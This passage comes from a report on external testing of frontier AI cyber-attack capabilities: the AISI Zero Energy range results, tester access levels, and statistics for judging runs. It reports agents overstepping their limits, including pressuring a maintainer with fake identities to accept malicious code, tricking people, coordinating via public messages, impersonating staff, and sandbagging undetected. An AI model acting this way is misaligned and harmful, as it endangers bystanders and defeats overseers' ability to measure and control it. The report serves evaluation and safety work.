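Both ranges were also easier than many real networks. They had no active defenders and little of the defensive software that companies often use, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a March 2026 finding by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that attacks by the models of the time were noisy and fairly easy to detect. A model could therefore finish The Last Ones with behaviour that would get it removed early from a well-run company network.

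In April, AISI drew a suitably narrow conclusion that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access, but that AISI could not say for sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

### Zero Energy

AISI built its next major range, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps to address that second question. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the design, and the NCSC helped to review the security architecture. The corporate, management and research parts of the company each have their own system for accounts and permissions. Staff sign in through a central service, administrators do sensitive work from a dedicated machine, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and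 the computers run protective software.

AISI deliberately left a weak route for models to find in the earlier ranges, but not in Zero Energy. This makes a success much more impressive, since the model has to find a way in that the builders did not know about. It also makes a failure harder to interpret, because nobody knows whether the network can be broken into until somebody does it.

Each model started on a Linux machine with a connection to the network but no login details. Its goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows computers in the research part of the network, which it had to prove by retrieving a stored secret belonging to the main administrator account. The secret worked much like the flag in a capture-the-flag challenge. AISI told the models the goal but not how to reach it, and they had no internet access.

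*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) dates the model's tests to 10–13 November 2026, the week before OpenAI launched it. AISI published the results on 1 December.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
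| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Leaving it out is reasonable, and counting it as a failure would hardly change the overall result.

News reports favoured the fastest run, in which GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing. The median run took almost three times as long and cost $168. That is still cheap, since the same amount would pay for less than three hours of a professional penetration tester's work at the $60 an hour that Lin and colleagues give.

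Some coverage went further and compared the five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range. As Thesis9 points out, this compares passing a test with making it. A fair comparison with people would need the time skilled professionals take to break into the same network.

AISI reported that both Astra models carried out "original and experimental security research", which it had not seen on its earlier ranges. It said the models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. This is a judgement about the models' behaviour, not a score, but it is consistent with the network's design. Because the network had no planted route, a model that only tried well-known methods in turn would probably have made no progress.

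### Zero Energy as a check on the "Critical" rating

Zero Energy is the closest thing so far to a direct outside check of OpenAI's claim that its Astra models are Critical at hacking. AISI concluded that the results support the rating for both models, citing OpenAI's condition that a model can carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. Meeting that condition alone is enough for the rating.

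The evidence supports some parts of that condition more strongly than others. The models certainly worked alone, with no human to correct them, but their goal was rather specific. AISI named the part of the network to take over and the secret to retrieve. An instruction such as "steal this company's research" would have left more for them to work out.

The attack was novel at least in the sense that AISI had not planned it. Judging whether experienced professionals would also find it new would require a close look at the logs.

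It is more debatable how hardened the network was. Zero Energy had many of the defences that security guidance recommends, but AISI turned off one family of Windows protections because it worked badly inside the simulation. The machines also lacked any security updates issued from September 2026 onwards. The network was smaller than most companies' and ran entirely on the company's own computers, with no cloud services, real users or old equipment. Thesis9 notes that a smaller network offers fewer ways in but also leaves less to search.

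*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, another outside tester, found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This may well be compatible with AISI's 11 successes out of 11 with the same model, despite the apparent contradiction, because Irregular and AISI attacked different targets and may have allowed different amounts of effort. OpenAI's condition does not define "hardened", so a tester who uses a strict definition could reject the Critical rating on evidence that another tester would accept.

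"From start to finish" is the least supported part of the claim. AISI had intended the models to break into the company's outward-facing machines first, but an error in the range's router settings let them reach protected internal services without doing so. Although the models still had no login details, AISI accepts that they in effect began with a foothold inside the network. The results therefore don't show that either model could have got in from outside.

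The head start alone does not explain the successes, because GPT-5.6 Sol apparently had the same advantage and failed every time. AISI adds that this older model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Still, AISI's results for the three models it tested are consistent with OpenAI's own ratings, which put GPT-5.6 Sol only at High.

The runs also left out the end of an attack, because each one stopped once the model had the administrator's secret. Zero Energy had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond. AISI therefore has no evidence on whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access or do real damage on a live network.

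Avoiding detection may be a relative weakness of GPT-6 Astra. In Irregular's short single-skill challenges, Astra succeeded at evasion 52% of the time, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it was clearly ahead of Sol on the other skills that Irregular reports. Astra might have failed more of its runs against a watchful security team than it did against the static defences, though nobody has yet published a test that would show whether this is so.

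Zero Energy does not test OpenAI's other condition. Success on one simulated company network can't show that a model can exploit unknown flaws in many real critical systems. The main evidence on this is still OpenAI's own trial with experts on two targets. AISI's tests also did not include GPT-6.2 Sol, the other model that OpenAI rated Critical in November.

AISI ran all of these tests without the models' cyber safeguards. That suits a check of a capability threshold, which concerns what the model is able to do, but it makes the results a poor guide to what a member of the public could do with GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI told The Guardian that it had launched the model with tighter safeguards on higher-risk security work and extra vetting for anyone who wants broader access.

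Most of these limits make the result less alarming, but some mean it may understate what the models can do. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". A better harness, a larger budget or a person steering the model could improve on them, and a criminal group would have no reason to keep to the test's restrictions. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

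### Saturation

A test is saturated when the best models pass nearly all of it. From then on it cannot show which of them is stronger, or how much stronger the next one is.

When AISI reported on Mythos Preview in April, it warned that ranges without defences would soon stop distinguishing between the most capable models. The Last Ones was first solved that month, and by July the leading American models were completing an average of 28.5 of its 32 steps. Two models solved Zero Energy the first time AISI used it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote after the results, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

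Irregular's results show that models can score similarly on a nearly saturated test even when their abilities differ widely. On Irregular's short network-attack challenges, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% and GPT-6 Astra 100%, the maximum, so the gap could not have been larger than six points. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run and GPT-6 Astra passed every run it completed.

A saturated range can still help identify weaker models. A new model that fails Zero Energy under the same conditions is probably behind the Astra models, and AISI plans to run other companies' models on the range. But if one of them also passes every time, the pass rate alone can't show whether it is level with GPT-6.2 Astra or far ahead. This makes capability thresholds harder to apply, because a developer that wants to show its model is still below some higher level needs a test that the model fails, and such tests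 are running out.

It is also hard to say how fast models are improving. AISI describes Zero Energy as significantly harder than The Last Ones but can't quantify the difference, so nobody can calculate a rate of improvement from the results on the two ranges. Going from 3 finishes in 10 on one range to 12 in 12 on the other is still plainly a large advance, and AISI says it has repeatedly had to raise its forecasts this year.

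Time and cost can still distinguish models that all pass. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both succeeded in every attempt at Zero Energy, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median time was a little over a third of GPT-6 Astra's, and it cost about 40% as much. However, a price cut would lower the cost, and faster hardware would shorten the time, without any change in the model's skill. Token counts avoid both problems. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, fewer than the 100 million that AISI had allowed Mythos Preview on a much easier range.

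Another solution is to update the tasks. OpenAI switched to flaws from the previous three months, which made ExploitBench-style tasks able to distinguish between models again, and it or anyone else could repeat this every quarter. However, scores on each new set can't be compared with earlier scores unless the tester also runs the older models on the new set.

Ranges are much slower to replace. AISI's next version of Zero Energy will have two starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside it, so that it can measure breaking in and moving around separately. This will fix the router mistake, but the range may not stay difficult for the Astra models for long. Active defences would probably make it harder. Evasion is the one skill in Irregular's published scores where GPT-6 Astra still fails about half the time. Zero Energy has neither active monitoring nor real-time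 response to intruders, but AISI said in April that it intended to build ranges with both.

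## What a tester must be given, and what can go wrong

AISI could run GPT-6.2 Astra through Zero Energy the week before its launch because OpenAI supplied the model early and without its cyber safeguards. Testers need the developer's cooperation for both. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides what a developer can provide into access to the model, information about it, and time to test it. Too little of any of these makes the tester more likely to miss a dangerous ability the model has (a false negative). It can also lead the tester to credit the model with an ability it lacks (a false positive).

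### Access to the model

With black-box access, a tester sends the model prompts and reads its output. This may include the chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before its answer, which can help show whether a failed run was a refusal, deliberate underperformance or a real limit. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals and the ability to fine-tune it (train it further on data the tester chooses). White-box access gives the tester a full view of the internals, along with the ability to read and change the activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes text) and use the gradients, which show how small changes inside the model would affect its output.

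A black-box tester sees only the behaviour that their prompts bring out, and rare behaviour is easy to miss. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in every 1,000 attempts on average. The chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is 1 − 0.999^n, which is about 10% for 100 attempts and 95% for about 3,000. A grey-box tester can instead read the model's log-probabilities, which give the probability of each possible next word on a logarithmic scale. The tester can add these up over the words of the dangerous answer to work out its probability, without waiting for the model to produce it.

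This saves a lot of work on short questions but helps much less with hacking. A successful attack on a cyber range can take many hours and countless forms, so the tester has no single text whose probability they could look up.

Fine-tuning helps testers avoid false negatives, where a model has a skill but doesn't show it, perhaps because it refuses or because nobody has found the right prompt. If a little extra training makes the model good at a task, it probably had the ability already. This inference gets weaker as the training gets longer, because the tester may be teaching the model something new. That hardly matters if customers can fine-tune the model themselves, since they could teach it the same thing.

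White-box access mainly helps testers detect concealment. GPT-6 Astra has sandbagged without detection, so a poor score and a normal-looking transcript are weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. Signs of sandbagging may still show up in the model's activations. Charnock and colleagues cite several studies in which white-box methods exposed behaviour that ordinary prompting had missed, but those studies used open models. When they wrote, in January 2026, no outside tester had tried such methods on a closed model, so the benefit for a model like Astra is plausible but unproven.

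### Why a tester needs two versions of the model

To check whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a tester needs access to a version without safeguards. If the public version fails a hacking challenge, the tester often can't tell whether the model lacked the skill or a safeguard stopped it from using it.

Developers use two kinds of safeguard, and turning off one does not remove the other. Classifiers are separate filters that check the text going into and out of the model, and a developer can disable them for a tester. Refusals come from the model's training, so avoiding them requires a helpful-only model, a version that never had this training. A tester who gets the ordinary model with its classifiers off may still count refusals as failures.

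The public version is the right one for measuring what somebody with an ordinary account could do today. Suppose a model solves 80% of a set of challenges with its safeguards off and 5% with them on. The 80% is the figure to compare with a threshold, and it also describes what a thief could do with a stolen copy. The 5% describes ordinary users until one of them finds a jailbreak, a way of getting past the safeguards. A developer that publishes only the 5% makes its model look safer than it will be once that happens.

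The gap between the two figures also shows how much depends on the safeguards. A tester has to attack the safeguards to find out how long they would withstand attack. That is a separate job, and it goes faster with inside knowledge of how they work.

### Information

Charnock and colleagues sort the information a developer can share into training data, deployment settings, the developer's own test results and its safety measures. Knowing the training data helps a tester spot contamination, which causes false positives, and guess which dangerous skills the model may have picked up. Deployment settings include the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before any user writes to it. A model may fail a task only because these instructions forbid it, and a tester who hasn't read them could record a false negative.

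The developer's own results are probably the most useful of the four for checking a capability claim. A tester who scores a model at 30% can't easily tell whether the elicitation was poor, but if the developer got 70% on similar tasks, it almost certainly was.

Companies may be reluctant to hand over full results, so Charnock and colleagues include a minimal form of disclosure in which the developer answers yes-or-no questions. OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This kind of disclosure takes little effort and is better than none, but METR had to take OpenAI's word for it. Full reports and transcripts would let a tester look for mistakes in the developer's method and see whether the developer had published only its best runs.

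### Time

Testers given one to three weeks can run their existing tests and find the obvious problems, but they usually can't design new tests, build a harness suited to the model, or repeat runs that went wrong. Most of the resulting errors are false negatives, where shallow elicitation misses a capability the model has. Rushed testers can also produce false positives, because they have less time to repeat a surprising success and check whether it was a fluke.

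Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Large tests can use up that time quickly. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours. A tester can do many runs in parallel, but must wait for another set after each round of changes to the harness or the prompts. A five-day window allows two such rounds, with little time left to read the transcripts.

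Besides adding delay, a longer testing window gives the developer more time to keep training the model, so the checkpoint it releases may differ from the one tested. Repeating a few of the tests on the final checkpoint would catch the larger changes.

More of one kind of access can only partly make up for a lack of another. Log-probabilities, for example, partly compensate for a short deadline because they reduce the number of samples a tester needs. But a tester with three days can't make use of thousands of pages of internal reports, and a complete description of the training data won't reveal a behaviour that shows up only in the activations.

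### Three access levels

Charnock and colleagues combine the three parts of access into levels, each of which includes everything in the one before:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with checkpoints, helpful-only versions, chain of thought and the option to disable classifiers | System prompt, sensitive topics in the training data, brief statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
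| AL2 | Fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over how the model picks its words, classifier responses | Detailed methods of internal tests, settings and tool configurations | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Activations, gradients, custom training methods, full access to classifiers | Full internal reports and transcripts, detailed contents of the training data | More than 20 business days |

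Suppose a model fails all ten of its runs on a cyber range. At AL1, the tester can conclude that the model fails with the prompts and harness they used. At AL2, they can fine-tune the model on similar attacks and, if it still fails, say with more confidence that it lacks the ability. At AL3, they can also search the activations for signs of sandbagging and read the transcripts of the developer's own runs to see whether the model ever succeeded.

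Testers need much less access to show that a model has a capability than to show that it lacks one. To find that GPT-6.2 Astra could take over the Zero Energy network, AISI needed a version of the model with its safeguards off and enough time, but it didn't need to see the model's internals. Deep access therefore matters most when a developer claims that its model is still below a threshold.

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for cases such as a very large jump or a release decision that depends on the test. They consider AL2 clearly within reach for the leading companies already. A model that its developer rates Critical would seem to fall under AL3.

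Sources define these labels differently. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (May 2026) use the same three levels in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. But they put the raw chain of thought and the system prompt at AL2, while Charnock and colleagues include both at AL1. A tester who reports "AL1 access" could therefore mean access with or without these two items, so a list of what the developer supplied is more informative than the label.

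AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for outside tests instead of levels. It requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". It recommends that testers also receive system prompts, information about training, existing internal results and known vulnerabilities where relevant to the test, and fine-tuning access where users can fine-tune the model. Tying access to the purpose of the test is sensible, since a tester checking one benchmark score doesn't need the model's gradients. But a developer and a tester can easily disagree about what is "sufficient", and the developer controls the model.

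Brundage and colleagues want to audit the company as well as the model, so they ask for a broader range of material, including model internals, training processes, how the company allocates its computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. How much an auditor should see would depend on the scope of the audit and the level of assurance. From records and interviews, an auditor could learn, for instance, whether a developer had run other tests and left out the unfavourable results, which access to the model alone would not reveal.

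### What testers have received

In 2025 Anthropic gave AISI and Apollo Research less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. That is less than a quarter of the 20 business days in the European code, so it falls short of even AL1. Outside testers of the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 had about a week.

Some testers have had much deeper access in other respects. OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI and CAISI several versions of their safeguards, along with design details, known weaknesses and the classifiers' scores. AISI and CAISI used these to look for ways past the safeguards. But Charnock and colleagues found no company that had given outsiders more than 20 business days, or more detail about training data than AL1 requires. They relied on published information, so private arrangements may have been more generous. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant access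 through individually negotiated contracts whose terms are rarely public.

Testers have also tended to receive models late. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026), Apollo Research complained that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. By then a company may have been using the model internally for some time. Apollo Research argues that such tests could not have caught an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It wants evaluators inside the company with the same access as employees. It has begun to take on this role and would benefit from the arrangement, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

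Governments can restrict access too. On 22 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model. AISI still tested a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, for four days before its November launch.

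### Developers' objections, and the replies

Developers have good reason to be careful, because a leading model is expensive to build and an outside tester is one more route by which a rival or a foreign government might steal it. Hurel and colleagues, whose study received funding from Google, consulted 39 experts and identified seven kinds of security risk from third-party testing. The risks include theft of the model, tampering with it, accidental exposure of secrets, stolen login details, and access that continues after the test ends.

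Some of these risks grow with the depth of access. For example, log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design, and a malicious tester could use a helpful-only model to plan a real cyberattack. Testers who work for several companies may also unintentionally carry ideas from one to another.

A developer can keep the model on its own servers and let testers use it through an interface that offers only the functions needed for the test. This makes stealing the model much harder, though a tester can still learn about its design from its outputs. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement.

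Charnock and colleagues would add accounts that expire automatically, permissions limited to what each tester needs, and logs of everything a tester opens. These precautions are ordinary in other industries. Companies already share secrets with financial auditors, possible buyers and penetration testers, so it is hard to argue that AI developers could never do the same. But a frontier model is an unusually attractive target, and routine precautions may not be enough against a determined government.

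Secure enclaves offer stronger protection in principle. These are sealed-off parts of a computer where a tester's program can run on the developer's data without either side seeing everything the other has put in. They are still awkward to use because all the parties must be online at the same time, and such tools are not yet efficient enough for large computations. Testers could use an enclave to check a limited fact, such as whether certain benchmark answers were in the training data, well before they could use one to run a 15-hour attack.

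Non-disclosure agreements are easier to arrange, but they can undermine the purpose of the test. An agreement that protects the model's design is reasonable, but if it also lets the developer block publication of the results, the public learns little from the tester's work.

Testing also takes up the time of the developer's staff, who have to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise the testers, often in the busy weeks before a launch. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to handle the testers, and using common standards so that the two sides don't have to negotiate every detail each time. Both would help, but a month of testing would still delay some releases, and a developer racing a competitor may care more about the delay than about the staff time.

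### The AISI incident

The conditions that make a hacking test accurate can also make it dangerous. In late July 2026, AISI tested seven models over 122 runs to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. The developers' cyber classifiers were off, and the models had internet access, as a real attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how some of the models acted against real people and organisations.

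AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to press a volunteer maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. Agents also tried to trick other people and other AI systems into running harmful code. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but it acknowledges that several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on an alert human.

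| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Nine runs in 43 is about 21%, but this can't be treated as the rate at which Mythos 5 misbehaves, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found the messages and reused the accounts and materials it had left behind. Most of the 17 actions belonged to a single sustained effort. Reusing earlier work is a problem for measurement as well as for safety, because a run that continues an earlier one is not a fresh attempt at the test.

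The agents used an internet connection that AISI had given them for downloading tools; they did not break out of the isolated system in which AISI ran them. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made it appear to the agent that the challenge could not be solved within the intended task. AISI thinks this pushed the models towards more extreme methods, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because some agents did the same with correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, because AISI had assumed that models with alignment training did not need this instruction.

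AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the activity began on 25 July, and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The alert came from AISI's general security monitoring, because AISI had no system for watching these tests while they ran.

### The pause and the changes

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October, its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most testing could resume. The institute had tightened controls on internet access, begun monitoring its tests live, and reviewed how it designs the tests and the systems they run on. The NCSC supported the work, some of which remains unfinished.

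AISI's riskiest hacking tests were still on hold in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated Critical at hacking. An accident at one testing body can therefore leave the public with less evidence just when a developer makes its strongest claim, especially if few others have the access and equipment to run the tests instead.

Anthropic similarly stopped outside cyber testing of its unreleased models for several weeks. Reuters reported that Claude models had reached the internet and other systems during security tests in three incidents, which Anthropic disclosed on 30 July and blamed on a misconfigured third-party test environment. The company resumed outside testing by 31 August, after adding safeguards.

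In its October update, AISI said its incident was one of several across the industry in which agents did things during tests that the testers had not intended, though the circumstances varied.

The danger is not confined to hacking tests. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 involving Trajectory Labs, a company that was running an alignment evaluation. The company's agents probed Epoch AI's site for weaknesses and impersonated staff, but they reached no private data. AISI had already published its lessons by then.

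### What testing offline costs

The simplest precaution is to cut the internet connection, as AISI did for Zero Energy, but this makes the test less realistic. A real attacker can look up documentation, download a specialised tool or read about a newly published flaw. A model without the internet has only what the tester installed and what it learned in training, so an offline score will tend to understate what it could do in a real attack.

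The lack of internet access matters much more when interpreting failures than successes. GPT-6.2 Astra's successes on Zero Energy are, if anything, more impressive because it worked offline. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret because it might have done better with a search engine.

Testers can recover some of the realism by installing a good set of tools in advance, or by allowing connections only to a short list of approved sites. AISI now intends to build finer controls like these into its cyber ranges, and to require a reason each time it grants internet access. Testers still need to choose the approved sites carefully, because a site that lets agents download code may also let them post messages to strangers.

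Attacks that depend on deceiving people are the hardest to test offline, since the people must be simulated too. AISI has begun to do this. In late September it published a simulated evaluation in which GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which target software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Such tests put no bystanders at risk, but a model that recognises the people as fake may treat them differently from real ones. In the July incident, AISI's agents contacted real people, and AISI still can't say when, or how far, the agents understood that those people were real.

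## From test runs to a verdict

At the end of a test, the tester has transcripts and a count, such as 3 successes in 10 runs. The count depends on the model's ability, but also on luck and on how the tester set up the runs, and some apparent successes may not be real. The tester has to account for luck, setup and false successes before comparing the count with a developer's claim.

### How the set-up changes the score

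Mythos Preview was still making progress on The Last Ones when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens, so its 3 finishes in 10 partly reflect that limit. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* shows the same pattern in seven earlier models, released between August 2024 and February 2026. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved their results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Raising the budget takes no technical skill, so anyone with the money can do it.

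AISI and Irregular found something similar on shorter challenges. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the success rate rises by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubles. If S is the success rate and T is the budget, then over the range tested

S(T) ≈ a + b × log₂(T)

where a is a constant and b is the gain per doubling. AISI gives the example of a model that might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so b is about 5.4 points. Another 5.4 points would take 100 million tokens, and the 5.4 after that would take 200 million. A tester who stopped at 2 million would have reported that the model hardly ever succeeds.

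About 8% of AISI's challenges went unsolved until the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. With the larger budget, a run cost only about $10 on average and always less than $60, so the expense comes from running many challenges several times each.

Giving a model more tokens doesn't always improve its results. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a joint testing exercise in which one model hit its limit of 2.5 million tokens in 19% of its failed attempts at Cybench, but doubling the limit made little difference. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that higher spending raised scores on Cybench but not reliably on BOTS v1, a test of defensive security work.

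A tester therefore needs to check whether the score has stopped rising. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) subtract the score at half the token budget from the score at the full budget, then divide by log₁₀(2), about 0.30. The result is the gain per tenfold increase in tokens, and they count anything below one point as weak growth. A model that scores 40% with 25 million tokens and 41% with 50 million is gaining 3.3 points per tenfold increase, so its score is still a minimum. All ten models they examined on AISI's capture-the-flag challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview levelled off near the top of the range. Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off at a low score, which suggests a real limit to its ability, at least with that harness.

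The budget also affects estimates of how fast models are improving. AISI's *More compute, more capability* puts the 80% time horizon of the leading models at roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

Evaluators also choose whether to tell the model if its answer is right. McFadyen and colleagues let models resubmit answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Resubmitting raised scores by 25 points when the models learned whether each answer was correct, and by 9 points when they didn't. AISI's hacking tests give this feedback, which is reasonable because a real attacker can usually tell whether an attack has worked.

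The harness affects how many steps a token budget allows. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) compared five harnesses that began sessions with between about 1,700 and 26,600 tokens of text. If a harness resends that text at every step and the tester counts it each time, 100 steps would use about 2.7 million tokens for the longest text and 170,000 for the shortest.

Small changes to the instructions can matter even more. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models the same 23 Cybench challenges under three sets of instructions, one of which included three extra sentences telling the model to solve the challenge legitimately. With those sentences, Grok 4.20 gave up almost at once on 18 challenges, although it had passed five without them. The researchers threw out these runs. Anyone who saw only the scores could have concluded that the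 model had very little hacking ability.

### What ten runs can establish

Suppose a model has the same chance, p, of finishing a cyber range on every run. If it finishes three runs out of ten, the best estimate of p is 30%, but a model with a true rate of 15% or 50% would also finish three out of ten quite often.

An exact 95% interval, also called a Clopper-Pearson interval, contains the success rates p that fit the result reasonably well. For 3 successes in 10 runs, the lower end is about 7%, the rate at which three or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is about 65%, the rate at which three or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. The calculation is simpler when every run succeeds or every run fails. For 12 successes in 12 runs, the lower end solves p¹² = 0.025, which gives about 74%. For 0 in 10, the upper end solves (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.025, which gives about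 31%.

| Result | Exact 95% interval | Where it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% | Claude Opus 4.6, The Last Ones |
| 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% | Kimi K3, 32-step company network |
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | Mythos Preview in April, The Last Ones |
| 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% | Mythos Preview in May, The Last Ones |
| 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% | GPT-6 Astra, Zero Energy |
| 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% | GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy |

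Many people use a shortcut instead, taking the observed rate plus or minus about two standard errors. For 12 successes in 12 runs, this gives an interval from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that twelve runs can prove the model never fails. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against such approximations for samples smaller than a few hundred. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026), the shortcut's intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time. The exact intervals nearly always contained it more than 95% of the time and were only modestly wider than the alternatives.

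To compare two models, a tester can use Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if both models were equally good. The May checkpoint of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 runs and the April checkpoint in 3 of 10, which gives a probability of 37%. The May checkpoint was probably better, since it also finished Cooling Tower, but these two counts don't establish that. A tester would need roughly 40 to 50 runs of each model to have a good chance of distinguishing a 30% success rate from a 60% one.

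Even the April model's 3 of 10 against 0 of 10 for Opus 4.6 could easily be luck (21%), but the May model's 6 of 10 against the same zero probably isn't (1%). On Zero Energy, the gap is so large that two failures by GPT-5.6 Sol would be enough to distinguish it from GPT-6.2 Astra, which succeeded in 12 of 12 runs (about 1%). The results for the two Astra models don't show that one is more reliable than the other, or that either is 95% reliable on this range. Showing 95% reliability would take 72 successes in a row.

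Larger samples can be less informative than they look. The Decoder reports that the gap on AISI's expert tier between GPT-5.5 (71.4%) and Mythos Preview (68.6%) is within the margin of error. Both percentages fit 21 challenges with five runs each, which would make the gap three runs out of 105. If the 105 runs were independent, the interval for Mythos Preview would be about 59% to 77%. But a model that solves a challenge once will often solve it again. If all five runs at each challenge ended the same way, there would be only 21 separate results, and the interval would widen to roughly 45% to 87%.

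These intervals account only for chance variation between runs. GPT-6.2 Astra's interval of 74% to 100% applies only to Zero Energy, with AISI's harness and budget. All 12 runs used that one network, so the sample size for company networks in general is one.

### Attackers who can try again

An attacker who needs only one success cares less about p than about the chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts. If the attempts are independent, this is

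1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model succeeds on 30% of attempts (p = 0.3) and gets five independent attempts (k = 5), it has a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of failing every time and an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. A model that fails on most attempts can therefore still be a serious threat.

Uncertainty about p also makes the chance of success over repeated attempts uncertain. Three successes in ten runs fit any value of p from 7% to 65%, so the chance of at least one success in five attempts could be anywhere from 29% to over 99%. Even after no successes in ten runs, p could be as high as 31%, which would give an 84% chance of at least one success in five attempts.

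However, attempts are often not independent. If a model always gets stuck at the same step, trying again won't help. On a live network, a failed attempt may also alert the defenders and make the next one harder.

Testers who want to rule out lucky successes may set a stricter standard. McFadyen and colleagues count a challenge as within a model's ability only if the model succeeds in at least two of five runs. A model with a 30% chance of success per run would meet that standard only 47% of the time, so although the rule makes sense for tracking progress, testers using it would often miss a capability that an attacker could use.

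Irregular suggests measuring cost per success, which is the cost of all the runs divided by the number of successes. If each run costs $10 and 30% succeed, each success costs about $33. The figure is high when the budget per run is very small, because hardly any runs succeed, and it rises again when that budget is very large, because the tester keeps paying for runs that have already gone wrong.

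### Why failures are weaker evidence

A single genuine success can show that a model has an ability, but the upper end of the interval never reaches zero, however many times the model fails. A tester would need 368 failures in a row to get it below 1%. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, so 368 runs at that price would cost about $62,000.

Those failures would still be evidence about only one set-up. None of the models AISI tested could finish The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester with a limit of 10 million tokens could have made hundreds of runs, calculated a very narrow interval, and been wrong about what the model could do.

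The transcripts help testers judge which failures are evidence of inability. A run that hit its token limit while still making progress reveals little about the model's limits. A run in which the model exhausted its approaches and stopped early is better evidence, though a different harness might still help. If a model gave up without trying, as Grok 4.20 did, the tester should change the instructions and rerun the test.

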